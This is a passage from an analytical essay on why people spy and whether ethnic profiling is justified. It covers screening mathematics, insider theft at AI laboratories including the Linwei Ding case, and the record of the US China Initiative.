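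Fang and Li answer this with a model in which potential spies respond to their chances of being prosecuted. If one group is more tempted to spy, prosecutors scrutinize it more until the added risk deters enough people to cancel the difference. Average and marginal conviction rates are then equal. It seems a strong assumption that potential spies respond this way, since the crime is rare and they have little idea of their chances. Fang and Li also report that the pattern holds among cases they consider marginal, which is more persuasive because it relies less on the model.

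They also found that when prosecutors charged someone with stealing a listed company's trade secrets, the company's share price reacted much less if the defendant was of Chinese descent. This suggests that investors thought those alleged thefts were less serious, which is another sign that the cases were weaker.

The evidence that prosecutors brought weaker cases against Chinese-named defendants is fairly good, but weak cases alone cannot explain relative risks as large as Nowrasteh's. If 25% of Chinese-named defendants and 11% of Western-named ones were innocent, counting only the guilty would reduce the relative risk by about 16%, so a ratio of ten would become 8.4. A difference in how hard investigators look at each group could have a much larger effect, but court records cannot measure it because they omit anyone the authorities did not investigate.

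### Flagging everyone from one country

Suppose, though, that an employer somehow knew the true rates. It has 3,000 employees, 900 of them from country X. Over the period it cares about, 1 in 200 employees from X and 1 in 1,000 of the others will steal secrets for a foreign government, a relative risk of five. These rates are invented and are far higher than any of the estimates above.

| | From X | Others | Total |
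|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Expected offenders | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Expected innocent employees | 895.5 | 2,097.9 | 2,993.4 |

If the employer flags everyone from X, it will catch 4.5 offenders on average, assuming it can recognize every offender it has flagged. It will also wrongly flag about 895 people, or 199 for each offender caught, and miss the 2.1 offenders from elsewhere, about a third of the total. Flagging 900 employees at random would catch two offenders on average, so using nationality catches about 2.5 more.

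Nationality is a weak warning sign because it is also common among innocent people. About 68% of the offenders come from X, but so do 30% of everyone else. A useful warning sign has to be rare among the innocent. Suppose that 60% of offenders copy large numbers of files they have no reason to use, and that only 2% of innocent employees do. Flagging everyone who does this would catch about four offenders and wrongly flag about 60 people. Most of those flagged would still be innocent, but there would be 15 innocent people for each offender, compared with 199 when flagging by nationality.

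The nationality flag does even worse with more realistic rates. If the rates were 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000, the relative risk would still be five, but the expected number of offenders among the 900 people from X would be only 0.045. There would be about a 96% chance that all 900 were innocent.

### Press's square-root rule

An employer could respond by checking everyone, but people from X more often. In *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009), a paper about security screening, William Press, a computational scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out how much more often to check them.

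His model has one offender hidden among *N* people. The screener knows the probability *r* that each person is the offender, and repeatedly picks someone at random to check. The screener can make some people more likely to be picked than others, but keeps no record of who has already been checked. If a person has probability *q* of being picked each time, it takes an average of 1/*q* checks to reach that person. The average number of checks needed to find the offender is therefore the sum of *r*/*q* over all *N* people.

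If the screener checks everyone equally, *q* = 1/*N* and the average is *N*. If the screener instead checks people in proportion to their risk, *q* = *r*, so each person contributes 1 to the sum and the total is again *N*. Profiling in proportion to risk is thus no faster than ignoring risk, because the screener wastes so many checks on the same innocent people in the high-risk group.

The best strategy lies between the two. Moving a small amount of checking toward a person reduces the average by an amount proportional to *r*/*q*². At the optimum, this reduction must be the same for everyone, or the screener could gain by moving checks from one person to another, so *q* should be proportional to the square root of *r*. Someone with five times the risk should get √5, or about 2.2, times as many checks.

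Applied to the invented workforce, with one offender to find, the results are:

| Strategy | Checks per person from X, relative to others | Average checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 3,000 |
| Square root | 2.2 | about 2,560 |
| Proportional to risk | 5 | 3,000 |
| Only people from X | no checks on others | no finite average |

Even the best strategy saves only about 15% compared with treating everyone equally. The last row has no average because the screener will never find an offender who comes from another country.

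Press's result depends most on the assumption that nobody records who has already been checked. That assumption suits an airport, where officers may not know whom their colleagues searched last month, but an employer can mark people off a staff list. If one check is enough to reveal an offender, the fastest method is to check everyone from X first and then everyone else, which takes about 930 checks on average, compared with about 1,500 in random order. The result therefore does not prove that profiling is inefficient for an employer doing a single round of checks.

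But staff can start spying at any time, so one round of audits is rarely enough. If the employer audits people at regular intervals and wants to shorten the average time that a theft goes unnoticed, the square-root rule applies again, even with perfect records. The delay before discovery is proportional to the time between a person's audits, which leads to the same sum of *r*/*q*.

The rule therefore limits profiling but still permits some unequal treatment. It also assumes that the screener knows the risks, that every check works equally well, and that the number of checks is the only burden. The first assumption is far from true for naturalized citizens. Without *p*, PERSEREC's figures are compatible with a relative risk of one, which calls for equal checks, and with a relative risk of ten, which calls for about three times as many.

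## How far the findings apply to AI laboratories

Companies that train advanced AI models hold secrets that foreign governments want, including the design of their computing clusters, their training methods and their model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computers could run the model. PERSEREC's findings may not apply directly to these companies. Divided loyalties were the strong motive for 24 of the 67 Americans who began spying in 1990 or later. If the same pattern held at AI laboratories, about a third of the employees who pass secrets abroad would act from loyalty to another country or cause.

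This inference assumes that laboratory staff resemble the spies PERSEREC studied and that the market for AI secrets resembles the market for classified documents. Both resemblances are partial, and some of the differences raise the expected share of loyalty cases while others lower it.

### Staff who are not citizens

PERSEREC counts only US citizens, while AI laboratories hire from all over the world. The best public figures on the workforce are indirect. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022, using the country of each researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. Among those working at American institutions, 38% earned that degree in China and 37% in the United States. The figures include researchers at universities and don't separate naturalized citizens from foreign nationals,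 so they are only a rough guide to who works at a laboratory today.

A foreign national who helps his own government has no divided loyalty in PERSEREC's sense, since he owes the United States no allegiance. A workforce with many foreign nationals probably includes more people attached to another country, so such attachment would explain a larger share of thefts.

But it would also raise the share of two other motives, coercion and career ambition. A security service can threaten parents or siblings who live within its reach, so coercion could be more common among laboratory staff than among recent American spies. An engineer who expects to return home also has an ordinary career reason to bring something valuable. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a man who takes files to Shanghai to found a company from one who takes them because he loves China. The share of stolen secrets that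 end up abroad could therefore rise a great deal without much change in the share stolen out of loyalty.

### Who wants the secrets

Few buyers other than governments have any use for naval codes, but every competing firm would like to know how a successful model was trained. This is a strong reason to expect money to matter more as a motive in AI laboratories than it has among American spies.

The Economic Espionage Act deals with the two kinds of buyer separately. Section 1831 covers economic espionage, where the foreign beneficiary can be a government or an organization that a government controls. Section 1832 covers theft of trade secrets and requires no foreign link. It applies to people who intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and who intend to injure the owner or know that they will. Herbig reports that by 2009 prosecutors had brought more than 100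 cases under Section 1832 and only six under Section 1831.

If loyalty were the main motive in 36% of the six economic-espionage cases, as in PERSEREC's recent cohort, and in none of the others, it would explain about 2% of the total. That figure is probably too low, because prosecutors can charge under Section 1832 when they cannot prove a link to a foreign state. Still, a laboratory should expect the motives for staff theft in general to be very different from the motives for theft on behalf of governments.

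Herbig also reproduces a federal prosecutor's list of six common scenarios under the Act. One involves theft sponsored by a foreign state. The others involve a disgruntled employee who offers files to the highest bidder, an employee who founds a competing company, a competitor that wants an advantage in an international contract, employees stopped at the airport with their employer's files, and a manager who collects documents before joining a rival. The list reflects the prosecutor's impressions, not a count of cases, but most of the scenarios describe people pursuing money or a better job.

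Even a conviction for economic espionage doesn't show that the offender was loyal to a foreign government. Someone who sells a chip design purely for cash, knowing that the buyer belongs to a foreign government, has committed the offense. The benefit to that government need not be economic, since the House committee that drafted the law said it could be "reputational, strategic, or tactical".

### Pay and vetting

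Many of the spies PERSEREC studied reportedly had trouble with debt. Senior AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and few of them would risk prison for the sums that most spies received. An engineer who wants more money can also legally take a job at a rival, as long as he leaves his employer's files behind. Loyalty should therefore be a relatively more common motive among those who do steal, because a higher salary would not satisfy someone who steals out of loyalty.

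High pay does not remove the financial motive. Noshir Gowadia, a stealth engineer, ran a consulting firm that earned at least $750,000 between 1999 and 2003, but the mortgage on his house on Maui was nearly $15,000 a month. When a contract in Australia fell through, he helped China design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect, and received $110,000. He had approached eight countries in all. He told investigators that he had wanted to help other countries with their aircraft, but added, "My personal gain would be business." A court sentenced him to 32 years in prison.

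Gowadia resembles a laboratory employee more than most people in the database do, because much of what he sold was expertise. The prosecutor said the case was about "know-how". An AI researcher who remembers which training methods failed can likewise save a competitor months of work without copying a file, and such help would be hard to detect whatever the motive.

Most laboratory staff have never passed a background check for a security clearance, so heavy debts and close ties to foreign governments are probably more common among them than among cleared staff. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the share of loyalty cases. The recent spies without clearances whom PERSEREC studied are a poor guide, since several were foreign agents who held no position of trust.

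The lack of clearances may affect how often staff are targeted more than it affects their motives. Herbig quotes one writer who thought China was good at placing agents where technology was still in development and not yet classified. Most commercial AI research is never classified.

PERSEREC's data on how people began spying may apply better to AI laboratories. About 60% of the recent cohort volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. If laboratory staff are similar, most of those who steal for a foreign government will have approached it themselves.

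### Motives in economic espionage

Dongfan Chung, the one economic spy in PERSEREC's database, is a good example of loyalty to a nation as a motive. Chung was born in China in 1936 and moved to Taiwan with his family as the Communists took power. He came to the United States for graduate school and became a citizen in 1972. He then spent decades as a structural engineer on aircraft and the space shuttle, mostly for Boeing and companies it later bought.

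In 1979 he met a visitor from a Chinese technical institute and later sent him his old course notes by sea freight. He wrote to him that he was proud of the achievements of "the Motherland" and "regretful for not contributing anything". Chinese officials gave him many opportunities to help. After a family visit in 1985, he came home with eight pages of questions from engineers at an aircraft factory, and he sent back 27 volumes of design manuals for the B-1 bomber through the Chinese consulate in San Francisco. By the time the FBI searched his house, he had taken about 300,000 pages from work. Herbig's account mentions no payment. A judge convicted him of six counts of economic espionage, among other offenses, and sentenced him to nearly 16 years in prison.

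Two details limit Chung's usefulness as a model for laboratories. He held a Secret clearance and worked on military projects, and prosecutors charged him with economic espionage rather than classic espionage only because nobody had marked the documents as classified. His loyalty to China also developed late. Herbig says that Chung and his wife were at first firm anti-Communists, like many people who grew up in Taiwan, and became curious about China only after it began to modernize in the late 1970s. An interviewer who asked him about China when he first joined the industry would probably have heard nothing alarming.

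Chung is the only economic spy in the database partly because PERSEREC had not added the others. By 2015 prosecutors had brought ten cases under Section 1831, and four American citizens had been among those convicted. Herbig says that Walter Liew's sentencing in 2014 came too late for her data, and that PERSEREC would consider Fei Ye and Elliott Doxer for inclusion later. The motives below are a rough reading of the four cases, not PERSEREC's coding:

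| Person | What he did | Likely strong motive |
|---|---|---|
| Dongfan Chung | Gave Chinese officials aerospace documents for more than 20 years | Divided loyalties |
| Fei Ye | Took microprocessor designs for a company he was setting up in China with provincial government funding | Money |
| Elliott Doxer | Offered Israel customer lists, employee lists and contracts from Akamai, an internet company | Divided loyalties |
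| Walter Liew | Sold state-owned Chinese companies DuPont's process for making a white pigment | Money |

Two cases of each are far too few to establish a ratio, although they fit the near tie in PERSEREC's larger count. They also show that loyalty can motivate spying at an ordinary technology company. Doxer, a Jewish American, e-mailed the Israeli consulate in Boston in 2006 and then spent months passing material to an FBI agent posing as an Israeli. Prosecutors said he described helping Israel as his main wish, though he also asked for payment.

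Other engineers are harder to classify. Quan-sheng Shu, a physicist from Shanghai who had become an American citizen, helped China obtain fuel systems for a space launch site and earned $386,740 in commissions from the French supplier. He broke export laws, and Herbig says he wanted both to help China and to enrich himself. At his sentencing he said he would never deliberately harm the United States, "the country I love".

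A more recent defendant, Gong, stole trade secrets from an American military contractor and traveled to China to seek state funding for a kind of chip used in radar. According to the US Department of Justice, he wrote in a 2019 e-mail that the trip had been a risk because of where he worked, but that he thought he could "do something" for China's military electronics. The e-mail is better evidence of national feeling than a funding application, since applicants can be expected to praise the funder's goals. But Gong was also seeking money for his own project, and he did not work at an AI laboratory.

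### Linwei Ding

The most thoroughly documented theft from an American AI company was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. He remained a Chinese national, so PERSEREC would not count him.

In the spring of 2022 Ding began copying internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages. They treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets. These described Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network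 card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They could help someone build a system for training large models, but they did not include any model's weights.

The order of events turned out to matter a great deal:

| Date | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Began uploading documents |
| June 2022 | Discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company |
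| Late 2022 | Visited Rongshu in China and began joining investor meetings |
| Early 2023 | Was setting up his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive |
| April 2023 | Made the last of the uploads at issue in the trial |
| Late 2023 | Applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai |
| November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the files to his own laptop and resigned from Google |

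While Ding was in China, an intern swiped his badge at Google so that he would seem to be in the office. Google found out about the Beijing presentation and locked him out of its network.

On January 29, 2026, a jury in San Francisco took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for each of seven categories of secret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), his lawyers argued that Google had not really kept many of the documents secret, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open them. They also argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

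### Why the espionage counts fell

The seven economic-espionage convictions were set aside. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that Section 1831 doesn't require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, so the lack of a Chinese handler did not defeat the charges, which depended on Ding's intent when he took the files.

The government's case against Ding was based on uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but its best evidence about the Chinese state came from the following autumn. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned to work with state bodies from the beginning. They also pointed to the December download, which came after the talent-plan application, but Chhabria said they had never presented it to the jury as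 a separate theft.

On June 29 the judge upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On August 20 the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023 Ding had at most developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

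The ruling may not be final, because the Justice Department is appealing it, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing his conviction for theft.

### Why the sentence was short

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay Google about $190,000. (Reports disagree about the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Mint gives $25,000.)

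The sentence was longer than the federal guidelines suggested. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Prosecutors had wanted 70 months, the Vietnamese news site Soha reports in *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

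The range was probably low for two reasons. The guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, and a range that starts at zero suggests that the court attributed little loss to Ding, who had not sold the files. The acquittal also removed the basis for an increase that applies when a thief meant to benefit a foreign government, which would have raised the range to at least 15 to 21 months before other adjustments. Even so, a short sentence was not unusual for this kind of crime. Herbig reports one-year sentences for both Ye and Doxer, whose convictions for economic espionage stood.

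### Ding's motives in PERSEREC's terms

Money was a strong motive for Ding. He wanted his company to succeed, and the judge found overwhelming evidence that he took the documents to benefit himself and the company.

The desire for recognition is a plausible second motive. The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, describes the defendant as a man who dreamed of becoming a successful entrepreneur. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's system. A prosecutor told the jury that he had "wanted more from himself than what his knowledge and experience could get him", which is close to the sense of failure that Charney thinks lies behind most spying.

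The case for divided loyalties rests mainly on Ding's own words. In his talent-plan application he wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", and in his presentations he cited the country's national policies on AI. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with a supercomputer and custom chips. But a founder seeking state funding and state customers would say and do all this whether or not he cared about China. The statements also date from months after the uploads, and Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime. Divided loyalties could be a third motive at most.

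Ding's case also shows how a database built from public reports could get a motive wrong. In January 2026 an FBI official said in the department's press release that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Seven months later the judge found too little evidence that Ding had even meant to benefit that government. Someone coding the case from the press release might have recorded loyalty as the main motive.

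The sanctions that followed the case are consistent with a commercial motive. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the startup investor MiraclePlus and three affiliated firms, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, in The Straits Times, reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. The dispute concerns a startup and its backers and involves no intelligence service.

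### Theft for a rival laboratory

A laboratory employee can profit from his employer's secrets without going abroad. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. It alleges that Li sold about $7 million of company stock, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files about xAI's Grok models before he left. These are one side's claims in a civil suit, unlike the jury's findings against Ding.

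If the allegations are true, Li's main motive was probably money, in the broad sense that includes a better job. He was already rich by most standards, so his case would be another sign that high pay doesn't prevent theft. The alleged beneficiary was an American company, which puts the case outside Section 1831. The case also has no counterpart in PERSEREC's data, because the US Army has no domestic competitor to which a soldier could take its plans for better pay.

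### What officials and laboratories say about recruitment

Official warnings about foreign recruitment give more detail on methods than on how often each motive works. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists bribing staff, extorting them and getting an agent hired among the ways to attack a laboratory. Bribery relies on money and extortion on fear. An agent who applies for a job on a government's orders, as Karl Koecher did at the CIA, has chosen a side before he is hired.

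In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a security standard for its most capable models that was meant to handle basic insider threats. Its safety policy placed insiders compromised by a state outside the standard's scope. This exclusion indicates how hard such insiders are to stop, but it is not evidence of how many there are or why they would cooperate.

The Justice Department's account of Ding's trial describes Chinese talent plans as a way to bring people to China to contribute to its economic and technological growth. Such a plan can appeal to patriotism, but it also offers funding and a career. Both Ding and Gong applied on their own initiative. A government that runs a talent plan doesn't have to work out who is loyal to it, because anyone with something valuable can come forward, including people who only want the money.

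### Insiders acting for the United States or an ally

These sources would contain little about a laboratory employee who stole out of loyalty to the United States, since neither PERSEREC's category of divided loyalties nor Section 1831 covers him. Section 1832 might not apply either, because an engineer who gives his company's model to an American intelligence agency may not intend anyone to profit from it. A separate provision also protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to officials to report a suspected crime. The lack of recorded cases is therefore poor evidence that such thefts don't happen.

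Patriotic employees would probably seldom steal from an American laboratory for the US government, because the government can buy most of what the laboratory makes and has legal powers to demand some of the rest. Patriotism becomes a more plausible motive if an employee believes that management is refusing to help with national defense or is hiding something that the government ought to know.

An allied government has fewer legal ways to get what it wants from an American company. An employee loyal to that ally may see no conflict with loyalty to the United States, as Ben-Ami Kadish claimed. Doxer's offer to Israel is the nearest example from the technology industry. Nowrasteh warned that prosecution figures may underrepresent allies, so a laboratory that relied on past prosecutions would probably underestimate theft for allies relative to theft for China.

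## Whether the findings justify ethnic profiling

A laboratory worried about theft for foreign governments might consider watching some employees more closely because of where they or their families come from. It could act on any of five things, which people often confuse:

- **Ancestry**: where a person's parents or earlier forebears came from.
- **National origin**: the country where the person was born or grew up.
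- **Citizenship**: the country or countries of which the person is now a citizen.
- **A specific foreign tie**: a particular relative, job, investment or official contact abroad.
- **Conduct**: something the person has done, such as copying files or hiding a second job.

These can point in different directions. Ben-Ami Kadish, who spied for Israel, was an American citizen by birth but had fought for Israel's independence.

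Ethnic profiling means treating people as more suspect because of their ancestry, ethnicity or national origin rather than their own conduct or specific ties. A laboratory that checks the contracts only of staff born in China is profiling, but one that asks all its staff to report foreign contracts is not, even though immigrants may have more to report. Rules about citizenship are harder to classify. A rule for Chinese citizens does not apply to Americans born in China, but an employer could adopt it as a pretext for excluding people of Chinese origin.

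### The argument for profiling

The case for profiling has five steps:

1. People of certain origins are over-represented among known spies.
2. Employees of those origins are therefore more likely to spy than their colleagues.
3. Origin is an accurate enough marker to be worth acting on.
4. Acting on it would lower the total risk of theft.
5. That benefit outweighs the wrong done to innocent employees.

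The over-representation of foreign-born people among identified spies is well documented. About a third of the recent spies in PERSEREC's database were naturalized citizens, and Nowrasteh found much higher rates of identified spying among people born in China or Iran than among native-born Americans. On the theft of company secrets, Lewis's *Criminalizing China* cites a 2019 news report in which the FBI's director told senators that the bureau had more than 1,000 investigations into economic espionage and attempted theft of intellectual property, and that nearly all led back to China. In 2020 the Justice Department said that about 80% of its economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. But the last two figures concern the country behind or benefiting from the theft, and a person of any origin can steal for China.

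The typical spy's background also changes over time. Roughly 80% of the spies in Herbig's 2008 report who began spying before 1990 were native-born, so a profile based on foreign birth would have missed most of them.

Over-representation doesn't mean that an employee from a given country is much more likely to spy. The relative risk for naturalized citizens with access to secrets could be from about one to ten, and investigators may look harder at some groups than at others.

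A better defense of this step rests on how foreign intelligence services choose recruits. In 2018 prosecutors charged Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen who had come to Chicago to study engineering, with acting as an agent of China, and a jury convicted him in 2022. A Chinese intelligence officer had asked him for background reports on eight people, all naturalized Americans born in China or Taiwan, most of whom had worked for defense contractors. The officer evidently chose them for their origin as well as their access.

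Governments can also threaten relatives within their reach, as Communist services did during the Cold War. In 2020 the Justice Department charged eight people over a Chinese campaign against a New Jersey man. They allegedly brought his elderly father from China to warn him that his family would suffer unless he went home. The aim was to bring back a fugitive, not to obtain secrets, but the same method could work on an engineer with access to secrets.

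Still, people on a recruiter's list have not necessarily agreed to spy, and the charges against Ji did not accuse any of the eight of agreeing. Foreign services also recruit people solely for their access. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds* that the Justice Department shut down websites posing as consulting companies. According to prosecutors, the sites offered paid research work to meet people with national security expertise. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with no Chinese ancestry, sold secrets to China after a similar approach on LinkedIn. About 60% of the recent spies in PERSEREC's data volunteered, so recruiters' preferences don't explain how they started.

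In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for a Washington technology think tank, Tromblay (2025) argues that insiders are the most damaging channel for Chinese economic espionage, and points to talent programs such as Thousand Talents. But these programs select mainly for expertise, and Thousand Talents recruited Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese background. Chinese intelligence is plausibly more likely to contact a Chinese-born engineer than a colleague born elsewhere, but nobody knows how much this raises the chance that the engineer will steal anything.

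Whether origin is an accurate enough marker depends partly on what the employer does with it. In the earlier screening example, flagging by nationality picked out 199 innocent employees for each offender. Firing people on that basis would be indefensible. But a supporter of profiling could reply that checking someone's access logs slightly more closely does almost no harm to an innocent person, so even a weak marker is good enough for that purpose. The supporter could add that disloyal employees hide their foreign ties, while birthplace is easy to find out and may predict those hidden ties.

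Many people with foreign ties are not immigrants. About half of the recent American spies with business or professional contacts abroad were born in the United States, so a search for hidden contacts that covered only immigrants would have missed them. Ancestry is an even weaker guide than immigrant status, since Nowrasteh's figures show no sign that Chinese ancestry raises the risk of spying among people born in the United States. Once an employer knows about a person's ties and conduct, ancestry probably adds no useful information about that risk.

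### The China Initiative

The best American evidence on what profiling would do in practice comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to counter trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. The initiative organized enforcement around one country, and critics said it singled out people of Chinese origin, although it was not a formal policy of ethnic profiling.

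The department never defined which cases belonged to the initiative. In December 2021 three journalists at MIT Technology Review, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao, published a database built from court records and the department's announcements. They found 77 cases against 148 people, of whom 130 (88%) were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, although many of the others were abroad and had never faced trial.

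The 88% is weak evidence of bias, because any program aimed at theft for China would probably produce many Chinese defendants. The cases against academics are stronger evidence, because prosecutors often accused them of hiding a Chinese job or grant rather than of stealing anything, and many of these cases failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) counts seven failed prosecutions between July and September 2021, five of which the government dropped within two days. In the seventh, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Tennessee engineering professor accused of hiding a Chinese appointment to get NASA funding.

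Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, faced charges of wire fraud, making a false statement and failing to report a foreign bank account. Yu (2024) reports in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* that the accusations concerned his disclosure of Chinese ties in grant applications, and that a court dismissed all the charges in January 2022.

Not every case was weak. A jury convicted Lieber of lying to the government about his China ties and of not reporting income from a Chinese university. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* quotes Emily Weinstein, a Georgetown analyst, who thought that grouping cases like his with espionage did more harm than good. She seems right. A scientist who conceals a contract may deserve punishment, but his offense is little evidence of how many people are stealing secrets.

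Some of the best-known failures predate the initiative. In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with stealing nuclear documents for China. According to ASEE Prism (2022), he spent nine months in solitary confinement and then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling data. A federal judge apologized to him.

In October 2014 the FBI arrested Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service in Ohio. Prosecutors accused her of taking information from a restricted database about American dams and lying about a meeting with a Chinese official. They dropped the case in March 2015, a week before her trial. The Commerce Department fired her anyway, and in 2022 it agreed to pay her about $1.8 million.

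Two months after dropping Chen's case, the government arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, and charged him with wire fraud for allegedly sharing information about a device called a pocket heater (Gorski and Toomey, 2021). His e-mails concerned a different device, and prosecutors dropped the case that September. An independent physicist could have told them before the arrest that the e-mails were about something else. Suspicion of scientists with Chinese contacts may have made such a check seem less necessary.

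The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its National Security Division, said he had not found prosecutors acting from bias, but that grouping cases by country had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, the department then adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states.

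### What happened to scientists

In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues used the affiliations listed on more than 200 million scientific papers to track scientists who returned to China. They also surveyed scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Of the 1,304 who replied, over a third felt unwelcome and 72% felt unsafe, according to *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023). SCCEI, a Stanford research center on China's economy, reports in a summary that 61% had considered leaving the United States and 45% avoided applying for federal grants.

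Those percentages may be too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole, since worried people had more reason to answer. The evidence from papers doesn't have this problem, and SCCEI reports that departures rose by 75% after 2018, with two-thirds of the scientists who left going to China. But the pandemic began soon afterwards, and China was also offering better jobs. Samson (2026) reports in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* that annual departures rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. If the 75% rise also ended at about 2,600 a year, some 1,500 scientists a year were already leaving around 2018, so much of the increase happened before the initiative.

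Choosing whom to investigate by foreign ties instead of ancestry removes the ethnic element, but the investigations can still do damage. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined the National Institutes of Health's inquiries into researchers' foreign links. It found that afterwards, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences and their work had less impact. Of the 12 scientists interviewed, most said their research had suffered, and only about half were of Chinese heritage.

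### Attempts at a revival

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose report directed the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative. Representative Tom Cole defended the directive as necessary to counter Chinese technology theft. Representative Chu and Senator Hirono wrote to the appropriations committees to object, with the support of 82 organizations. Asian American Scholar Forum's *Coalition of Over 80 Asian American Advocacy Organizations Secure Removal* (2026) reports that Congress removed the language before the final vote.

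Some lawyers think the China Initiative has returned without the name. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, on a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China. Some of his clients had their homes searched or were stopped at the border, but most of the investigations had not led to charges. A defense lawyer's caseload is a poor measure of national policy, but it may be the earliest sign available, since investigations without charges rarely appear in public records.

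Another lawyer, Clay Zhu, said the authorities had moved from criminal cases to less visible civil enforcement, according to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. If he is right, counting prosecutions will miss much of the change. Criminal cases have continued, though. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, pleaded guilty in April 2026 after the authorities accused him of smuggling *E. coli* samples and concealing his membership of the Chinese Communist Party. The government deported him after four months in detention.

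Congress has also considered rules based on citizenship. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* describes a House bill that would deny intelligence funding to national laboratories unless they restricted access by foreign nationals of designated countries. The restriction would not apply to a Chinese-born American.

### Whether profiling would lower the risk

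Even if one group poses a higher risk, watching it more closely may not reduce the total number of thefts, because foreign intelligence services can adapt. In 2002 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, showed how terrorists could defeat a secret airport profile by sending members on harmless flights to learn whom the system flagged, then using the others for the attack. An intelligence service could more easily defeat profiling by origin at a laboratory, because staff would soon notice who was getting the extra checks. The service could then approach someone else.

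Profiling can also create a motive to spy, since resentment at work has led some people to do so. Security policies can drive away talent too. A famous example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. The government revoked his clearance in 1950 because it suspected him of being a Communist, then held him in the United States for five years. After it let him leave for China, he became a leader of its missile program. Historians still argue about his politics, but the United States lost his expertise either way.

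A rough calculation suggests that profiling could backfire even if it drove away only a few employees. In the more realistic version of the screening example, a laboratory's 900 employees from one country included an expected 0.045 offenders. If profiling led just 1% of the 900 to join a foreign competitor, nine engineers would take what they remembered with them, which is 200 times the expected number of thieves. A departing engineer usually does much less damage than someone who steals a model's weights, so this doesn't prove that profiling does more harm than good, but the loss of staff is large enough that any assessment of profiling should include it.

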